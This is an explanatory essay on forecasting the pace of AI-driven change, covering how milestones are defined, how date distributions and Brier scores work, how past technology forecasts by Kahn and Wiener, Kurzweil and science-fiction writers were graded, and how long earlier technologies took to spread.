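# Forecasting the pace of AI-driven change from early evidence, and the risk of anchoring on worst-case scenarios

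## What a forecast of pace has to state, and how it is scored

Technology forecasting means estimating how good a technology will become, how fast people will adopt it, and what will change once they do. Companies use these estimates to decide what to build, and governments use them to decide what to regulate and when. The pace of a technology is how fast a stated quantity changes, or how long it takes to reach a stated level. Pace is hardest to forecast early on, when the record covers only a few years and the changes people care about most have not happened yet.

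Forecasts from the past three years put the arrival of AI systems that outperform people at everything, or nearly everything, anywhere from about 2028 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but some arises because forecasters are dating different events, or because someone has reduced a wide range of dates to a single year.

### Capability, adoption, intensity of use and effect

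Suppose somebody asks when AI will take over programming. The question has at least four answers, each with its own date.

Some forecasts concern capability, meaning what AI systems can do under test conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. At a success rate of 80%, the best figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

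Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. Between 78 and 79% already used them, and 51% of professionals used them daily. Agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, came later. *Agents on a leash* (2026), also from Stack Overflow, reports that the share using them daily at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

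Intensity of use is how much of the adopters' work the technology does. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human ones and ran it on code posted to GitHub. Among US contributors, AI's share rose from nothing in 2020 to about 30% at the end of 2024. That figure mixes intensity with adoption, because it includes programmers who used no AI. The share also depends heavily on whose code is measured. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code by October 2024, and a claim by Anthropic's chief executive in September 2025 of 70 to 90%.

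The remaining thing to forecast is the effect of use, which is a change in output, jobs, science or harm. The journal version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates the gain in code contributions at 3.6%, up from 2.4% in the preprint. Experimental results are less clear. METR (2026) had previously found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. It started a larger trial in August 2025, but so many developers refused to work without AI that METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. By November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, one very unusual firm, was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

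The forecast that half of professional programmers would use AI daily had come true by 2025. The forecast that AI would write a quarter of the code had come true by the end of 2024 at Google and for American Python code on GitHub, but the GitHub evidence indicates that programmers were not yet producing a tenth more. Two people who forecast different milestones from these three could give dates years apart even if they agreed about AI.

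The measure used to score a forecast can also change. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) draws on Stack Overflow's surveys, whose respondents are volunteers. Until 2025 the survey asked about AI tools in the "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work, and it identified professionals differently. A forecast that 90% of professional developers would use AI by 2026 could come true or fail because of these changes alone.

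Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use a coarser division into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Next, firms and individuals build it into widely used products and workflows, a stage that covers both adoption and intensity. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or security. They point out that computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the transformation, so "AGI by 2030" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability across the board) and "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. The same person can hold both views. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of economists, AI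 company staff, policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). Most of the experts expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term.

### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

How a forecast defines its milestone can change the predicted date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. The survey asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

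This gap is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain it by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That contradicts the survey's wording, since both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap, including that some respondents ignored this instruction. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job likely to be among the last to go, which may have made people think of obstacles. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation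 is right. The 69-year gap is therefore a poor estimate of the delay between capability and deployment. It is better evidence of how much wording can change an answer. The format of a question can also change answers, and it alone shifted the halfway date for machine intelligence from 17 years away to 34.

More recent forecasts have used still other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel of experts in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its forecasts that November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

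| Term | What the system must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
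| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |

Differences in definition cannot explain the whole spread of dates. The last row requires more skill than the row above it, yet its date is decades earlier. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress came out between the two forecasts, so the later one could draw on new evidence, but the two groups also weigh evidence differently. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that people who share a definition and the same data still disagree widely.

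### A date is a distribution

Nobody can know what year such an event will happen, so a serious forecast spreads probability over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. An interval is a range of dates with a stated probability of containing the event. The tail is the small probability assigned to the latest dates, including the chance that the event never happens.

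The expert panel's AGI forecast shows how much a single year leaves out. The headline year, 2050, is a median that assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, leaving a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers. Someone who hears only "2050" doesn't learn that there is a one-in-five chance of AGI within about 13 years and the same chance that it won't arrive this century. Two forecasters could both say 2050 and differ widely on those two probabilities, which are the ones a planner most needs.

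Distributions over dates also tend to be lopsided, because an event can't arrive earlier than now but can be late by almost any amount. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, AI forecasts are also lopsided because growth in computing power and the research workforce will probably be slower in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. When a distribution has a long tail of later dates, the single most likely year, the mode, falls before the median.

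Confusing the mode with the median led newspapers to misreport a change in forecasts in early 2026. The same group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, placed the decisive events in 2027, which was the mode of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. His median at the time was 2028. Newspapers compared the old mode with new medians and reported a long postponement, which the AI Futures Project objected to in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030, a shift of two to three years, but the mismatched comparison gives nearly four.

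A usable forecast of pace states the quantity and the level it must reach, the population, how the quantity will be measured, the probabilities by date, and any conditions attached. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 omitted enough of these details that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define a more precise version before assigning that version a probability (about 6%). Redwood Research also wished that Anthropic had predicted some intermediate steps, which outsiders could have checked sooner.

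### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% chance happens. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

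The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both accuracy and usefulness. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecast over dates can be scored the same way once it is split into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event will happen by the end of 2030.

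In an invented case, Ana gives an event a 5% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens. Ana scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and Ben scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Ben's lower score is better, but one outcome doesn't show that Ana's forecast was foolish.

But events with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. Suppose Ana and Ben gave the same answers to twenty similar questions, and only this event occurred. On each of the other nineteen, Ana scores 0.0025 and Ben 0.09. Ana's average over all twenty is then 0.0475 and Ben's is 0.11, so Ana was the much better forecaster. If six of the twenty had happened, the averages would be about 0.27 for Ana and 0.21 for Ben. We can't tell from the single event which of these cases we are in. It is some evidence for Ben's number, since it was six times as likely on his number as on Ana's, but a modest amount of other information could outweigh it.

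If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from randomness that no forecaster can remove. The first is zero when p equals q, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by raising or lowering their numbers to look prescient or sober.

AI forecasts are hard to score for two further reasons. First, the answers to twenty questions about the same year of AI progress will tend to be all fast or all slow, so they provide far fewer than twenty independent tests. Second, the outcome may itself be an estimate. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make AI progress at least 1.7 times faster by November. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's work at Anthropic that this has happened, which would mean a score above 0.92. But they derive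 the 1.7 from METR's estimate of the total speedup, which was about 2, with anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising.

### Reference classes, base rates, anchors and worst cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new case to. For AI, it might be electricity and the steam engine, or smartphone apps, and the choice can change the forecast by decades.

The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in the reference class. If 3 of 20 comparable technologies had reached half of all firms within ten years, the base rate would be 15%, and a forecaster could start there and adjust.

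An anchor is a previously encountered number or picture that pulls a later estimate towards it. Someone who has just read a headline containing "2027" may name an earlier year than they otherwise would, even if the headline gave no reason for that date.

A worst-case scenario describes a very bad outcome, for planning or warning, and may or may not include a probability. Its details are meant to show what people might have to cope with, so the amount of detail doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is.

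### What is likely, what is possible, and what to prepare for

People often confuse what is likely, what is possible and what to prepare for. The likely outcomes are those that together hold most of the probability. Calling an outcome possible is a much weaker claim, since it is true of an outcome with a 3% chance as well as one with a 60% chance. What to prepare for depends on the probability of an outcome, the size of the loss it would cause and the cost of preparing for it.

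A made-up example shows how the last question differs from the others. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an accident that would cost 1,000, and a precaution costing 10 would halve the damage. The precaution saves 0.03 × 500 = 15 on average, so it is worth buying, as it would be at any probability above 2%. The buyer can still consistently believe that the accident almost certainly won't happen. Sarma and colleagues make the same argument about defense planning, where a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11 calls for thorough plans even if officials think it improbable. The existence of a plan therefore doesn't show that the planners expected the event.

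In his response to the AI Futures Project's November update, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, separated how likely an early date is from how to plan for it. He put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that others had begun to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline, or what they expect if nothing unusual happens, rather than as a possibility. He still considered a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it counts on the crucial events coming in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

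## How past forecasts of technological change turned out

Most forecasts of AI's pace can't be graded yet because their dates haven't arrived. The dates of hundreds of older technology forecasts have passed, and several researchers have graded them. In most of their collections, between a third and a half of the forecasts came true roughly on time. People disagree sharply about how hard the forecasts were and how strictly the researchers graded them, both of which affect how good this record is.

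### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list after the century ended.

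Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the experts wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking, with 3 meaning "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts of business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home, cheap worldwide communication and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defense.

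About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was getting cheaper and more capable every year, and the falling cost let more people experiment with it, which kept it improving. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with a single list of forecasts.

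Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this as a strong claim, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from 17% to 83%, so the main hundred should have been above 83%. Their wording could also be read more weakly, as giving most of the items a good chance, say 65 to 90%. Someone who gave all hundred a 90% chance and saw 45 of them happen would have an average Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

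### Larger collections

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field didn't help. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. The forecasters were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves, which is discouraging for anyone forecasting AI's effect on jobs or output.

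In *Megamistakes* (1989), the marketing professor Steven Schnaars argued that most forecasts of growth markets had failed, usually because forecasters were too enthusiastic about the technology. They overestimated how fast it would spread because they gave too little thought to its price and to whether customers wanted it. The book is a good catalog of how forecasts go wrong, but it draws heavily on vivid failures, so it is less useful for estimating how often they do.

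In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), working for the US Defense Department, tested whether nine attributes of technology forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence. Forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones, and forecasts made from quantitative information were the most accurate. Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than others. They found the same for forecasts about robots and autonomous machines, but could not explain either result from their data.

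The most detailed exercise of this kind is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which Mullins, a co-author of that study, later carried out for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covered 769 forecasts from 16 reports, most of them published between the 1960s and 1990. The forecasts were all for at least ten years ahead and concerned population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. The research team established what had happened for 435 of them, then dropped 12 with extreme errors, leaving 423.

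A forecast counted as successful if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. By this rule, 152 of the 423 forecasts succeeded, or 36%. Technology forecasts did about average, at 37%, and economic forecasts did worst, at under 20%.

The success rate hardly changed with the forecast horizon. It was about a third for ten-year forecasts and 37% for those of more than twenty years. Because the rule for counting a success allowed larger errors in longer forecasts, this suggests that errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

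Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beat uninformed guessing, but the data don't support this for some methods. Forecasts based on asking experts succeeded only 17% of the time, while guessing would have succeeded an estimated 21% of the time. The statistical test was designed to detect methods that did clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method did better than guessing.

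Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, at 49%. This is weaker evidence for trends over experts than it appears, because the comparison is partly between source documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, while half the trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, and population is easier to project than most things.

Japan's government has surveyed large panels of experts about every five years since the early 1970s, asking when they expect hundreds of specific developments to occur over the following three decades. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Later checks on the early surveys found that roughly two-thirds of the developments had happened at least in part, but only about three in ten had happened in full. People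 tend to quote the higher figure, although the lower one is closer to what the American studies found.

### Kurzweil's 86%

The longest argument over a single forecaster's record is about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who believes that information technologies improve along predictable exponential curves. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for that year and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 86%. He still gave that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he named self-driving cars as a prediction that hadn't worked out.

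Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, got very different results from the same material. He divided it into 172 predictions and had volunteers mark each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Among nine volunteers who answered his own appeal, 42% of the marks were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, was harsher, with 30% of marks true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

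Part of the gap comes from how the predictions are interpreted. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He counts this as correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and wore hearing aids containing computer chips. He had also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counts music players and cameras as portable computers. He rates some predictions that were a few years early as essentially correct, arguing that the book referred to decades rather than exact years. Each of these interpretations is defensible, but they all raise his score.

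Another part of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a single prediction. Kurzweil has counted the book's predictions for 2009 in two ways. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives one tally, in which he found 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in all. The book forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half, which took no foresight, true. The sentence scores 50% if it is counted as two predictions and zero if it is counted as one.

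The strictest grading of Kurzweil used a different list, dated predictions that Wikipedia had compiled from several of his books, and required each to be true as written. Four of the 59 passed, or 7%. His published scores therefore range from 7% to 94%. The lowest and highest scores cover different sets of predictions, but the scores of 30%, 42%, 86% and 94% are all for one book's predictions about a single year.

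Armstrong's volunteers judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions correct. Armstrong considers that respectable for such specific claims, but thinks Kurzweil is much worse at judging his own record than at predicting the future. Kurzweil complains, fairly, that critics pick out his misses. He cites a commentator who listed three of his successes and five supposed failures and ignored more than a hundred other predictions. That complaint doesn't apply to the volunteers' assessment, which covered the whole set.

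The same book described 2019, and Armstrong repeated the exercise after that year had passed. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 24% of all the marks that graders gave were on the true side, 52% were false and 15% were weakly false. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality repeatedly failed. When the marks are averaged for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions come out closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

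Some of the failed predictions may only have been early. Speech recognition and live translation, for example, became good enough for everyday use years later than predicted. Two other predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but looked true a year later because of the pandemic. The technology had been available for some time, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

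### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well reasonably thoughtful people who aren't famous for forecasting predict technology. He commissioned a research firm, Arb Research, to grade predictions by the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their essays, interviews and nonfiction books, and covered about a third of that material. It graded hundreds of predictions, nearly all about developments at least thirty years away. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges the writers neither great nor terrible as forecasters.

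The counts come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), which leaves ambiguous cases and near misses out of its percentages. The last column below counts them as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ambiguous cases left out | Right, ambiguous cases counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
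| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Excluding ambiguous predictions makes a moderate difference to the writers' overall accuracy, but it can make a large difference for smaller groups of predictions. For example, 73% of Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do were right if the ambiguous ones are excluded, and 48% if they are included.

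Karnofsky's favorable reading depends as much on how hard the predictions were as on the percentage that came true. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, and Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got 1 hard prediction right and 16 wrong, and Karnofsky doesn't defend his record.

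The wording of the predictions supports the unfavorable reading. Most have no date, so Arb often assigned them the average horizon of the author's dated predictions. Some passages that Arb marked as right say only that something "may well" happen, others say that a trend already under way will continue, and one is a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. A grader who excluded these passages and counted near misses as misses would find fewer correct predictions. The same strict approach gave other well-known futurists, such as the physicist Michio Kaku and the business writer Patrick Dixon, scores of 10% or less.

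Context can also change a grade. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, even though a person orbited the Earth in 1961. Arb argued that Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people, because the surrounding passage describes an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon. *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* had already called his forecasts for 2000 bold and accurate on the whole, in reply to a critic who found them laughably inaccurate.

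Using a machine to find and grade predictions doesn't remove the problem. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two OpenAI models from 2024 read an article by Asimov, and one of them found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. Where the machine and Arb had graded the same prediction, their scores matched in 7 cases out of 10, after Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the machine's scores closer to Arb's.

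The two camps are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether long-range predictions contain any information, and he thinks that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be reason enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. His argument is about what to prepare for, and it doesn't require the forecasts to be likely. The strict graders ask whether someone could have relied on a given prediction, and in most cases nobody could have. Karnofsky adds that today's AI forecasters work harder than the novelists did, using surveys, long reports and explicit probabilities. That should help, but only if the numbers that go into the reports come from knowledge of the subject.

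### Reactors, videophones, solar panels and mobile phones

Grading forecasts as right or wrong hides how far off they were. The size of the error is easier to see in numerical forecasts of adoption, some of which were too high and others too low.

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Actual capacity that year was about 98 gigawatts. The commission was extending a real trend, since utilities were ordering reactors rapidly and demand for electricity had been doubling roughly every ten years. Then demand growth slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, construction costs rose, and utilities canceled more than a hundred planned reactors.

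AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a small video screen, went on sale in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month. The company talked of a million sets by 1980, but the service never got beyond a few hundred. The machine worked, but it was expensive, there was hardly anyone to call, and many people didn't want to be seen while on the phone. Video calls became ordinary about four decades later, as a nearly free feature of devices that people had bought for other reasons.

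Solar power, by contrast, grew much faster than projected. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency made similar errors for years because it kept projecting that annual installations would level off, but they kept rising. It has replied that its main scenarios show the consequences of existing policies and aren't forecasts. That distinction is fair, but many readers used the numbers as forecasts, and besides missing changes in policy, the agency underestimated how quickly panels would become cheaper.

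The best-known underestimate is probably the weakest as evidence. In the usual story, AT&T asked the consultants McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones there would be in 2000, and McKinsey predicted 900,000. The United States alone turned out to have about 109 million subscribers. In *The Economist*'s 1999 version, the 900,000 was a forecast for the whole world, but most later versions make it a forecast for the United States. The retellings don't quote the study itself, so the story remains an anecdote unless someone produces the study.

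People repeat these cases because the errors were so large, which makes them a poor guide to how often such errors happen. Reports of successes are selective too, since a futurist who gets only 5% of 300 predictions right still has 15 hits to publicize. The graded collections were meant to avoid this selection bias, and they do so to different degrees. Albright's panel rated a complete list. Karnofsky chose his three writers without checking how their predictions had turned out, but writers whose predictions aged badly may have been less likely to stay famous. Mullins's team took every gradable forecast it could find in its documents, but Open Philanthropy had chosen those documents partly for their rigor, and the team had to drop more than 40% of the forecasts because it couldn't establish what had happened.

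### Do people overestimate the short run and underestimate the long run?

Roy Amara, who headed a California forecasting organization called the Institute for the Future, is the source of the popular saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this saying, known as Amara's law, were reliable, forecasters could improve their predictions by lowering their near-term expectations and raising their long-term ones.

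Collections of past forecasts that have been checked against outcomes give little support to the idea that long-range forecasts underestimate the pace of change. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Mullins found the same for forecasts of ten years or more, and the longer forecasts showed no tendency to predict events too late.

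However, an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened, which was the case for 236 of Mullins's 423 forecasts. Those events came about a year earlier than predicted on average, with a typical error of six years in either direction. For nearly all of the other 187, the event hadn't occurred when the team checked, often long after the predicted date. The few exceptions were forecasts that something would stay the same, for which nobody searched for a date. If we include the events that hadn't occurred, forecasters tended to expect things too soon or to expect things that never came.

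Of the 58 expert forecasts in the final sample, 19 came true, on average about six years before the experts expected, and 39 didn't. The experts expected too many developments, and they expected the ones that did happen too late. Some of the six-year gap may come from how the forecasts were graded, because the RAND report occasionally forecast things that seemed to exist already. For example, it forecast a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

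Kurzweil's record contradicts Amara's law more directly. His twenty-year predictions did worse than his ten-year ones, mostly because he expected too much. The thirty-year forecast for nuclear power also contradicts the law, because it was ten times too high. The solar projections were too low for both the next few years and the next twenty. The Picturephone fits the law, and the mobile phone story would fit its second half if it were true. The law doesn't specify when the short run ends, so people can nearly always find a date at which it worked. It is also about effects, while most of the graded forecasts concern inventions, dates and quantities. These records therefore can't rule it out entirely, but they do show that it isn't a safe rule for correcting a forecast.

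### How wide the margin should be

Mullins's figures allow a rough estimate of the margin of error a new forecast needs. About 36% of the long-range forecasts came true within 30% of the predicted time. Another 20% came true outside that window, about 10% early and 10% late if they split evenly, as the errors did overall. The remaining 44% or so hadn't come true when the team checked.

Suppose that in 2026 someone's best guess is that an event will happen in 2036. Based on this record alone, they should put the chance of it happening between 2033 and 2039 at about one in three, the chance of it happening earlier at one in ten, and the chance of it happening later or never at a little more than half. This spread is much wider than most people would naturally choose, and it is weighted towards delay. It is only a starting point, because the sample mixes forecasts about technology with ones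 about population and economics, and most of them looked more than ten years ahead.

There is some reason to use a narrower margin for forecasts of AI capability. They concern computing, the field with the most accurate forecasts in two of the collections, and they can often extend a measured trend, the most accurate method in Mullins's collection. Even so, about half of the trend forecasts were wrong. Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy need a wider margin, given Wise's finding about effects and how poorly economic forecasts did. For adoption, the nuclear and solar cases suggest assigning some probability to outcomes several times higher or lower than the central figure, and a little to outcomes ten times higher or lower.

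Forecast errors can shrink as evidence comes in. *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* (2015), which covers medical technologies, reports that frequent revisions improve accuracy. The International Energy Agency revised its solar projections every year and still erred in the same direction, so forecasters also need to check whether their recent errors all went the same way.

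## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Forecasters who distrust old predictions can look at how fast earlier technologies spread. Economists have measured this for dozens of technologies over two centuries, and their results provide base rates for AI's pace. Many of the delays lasted decades, but a "delay" can mean the time before a country starts using a technology, before half its people or firms have it, or before it raises output. People often confuse the three.

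### From invention to first use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. This figure is closer to the delay before a country starts using a technology, averaged over rich and poor countries, than to the time the technology takes to spread through an economy.

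Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn worked backwards from later statistics, such as shipping tonnage or the number of telephones. Use of a new technology tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly. If two countries' fleets are growing at different rates in 1900, the faster-growing one probably started later. In simplified form, their curve is

y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

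where y is the logarithm of use in year t, after an allowance for national income, and T is the year the country started. The last term climbs steeply just after T and then flattens, so the bend in the data reveals T. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The constant a reflects how intensively a country uses the technology, so a country can start early and still use little of it.

In a 2008 draft of the same paper, for example, Comin and Hobijn date steamships from an American patent of 1788 and estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The estimated lags for this one technology range from 25 to 171 years.

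For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology in the draft, the method gave a start date more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded these results. The remaining lags had a median of 35 years but an average of 47, because some very long delays raise the average. All 15 technologies became important, and failures such as the Picturephone are not among them, so these figures apply only to technologies that eventually succeed.

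Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), used nearly the same method on 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Their results for individual technologies are more useful than the average.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 |
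| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of these differences come from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its first commercial service, in Norway, but electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype. Their data on electric vehicles begin in 2010, 37 years after that prototype, so their estimate for electric vehicles may partly reflect when the data start.

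Other differences in how long technologies took to spread are real. Oxygen steelmaking, kidney transplants and solar cells all date from the early 1950s, yet solar power took four times as long to spread as the other two. Solar electricity cost far more than the alternatives for decades, while the new steel process saved mills money early on. Despite the long wait, solar grew quickly once it became cheap, and the International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated its growth.

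### Hybrid corn and profit

The classic study of why some places adopt new technology faster than others is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957). Hybrid corn, made by crossing inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties. *Hybrid Corn* fitted an S-curve to its share of corn acreage in each American state and in smaller districts. Three numbers then summarized the differences between places: when hybrid corn arrived, how fast it spread and the share of acreage at which it leveled off.

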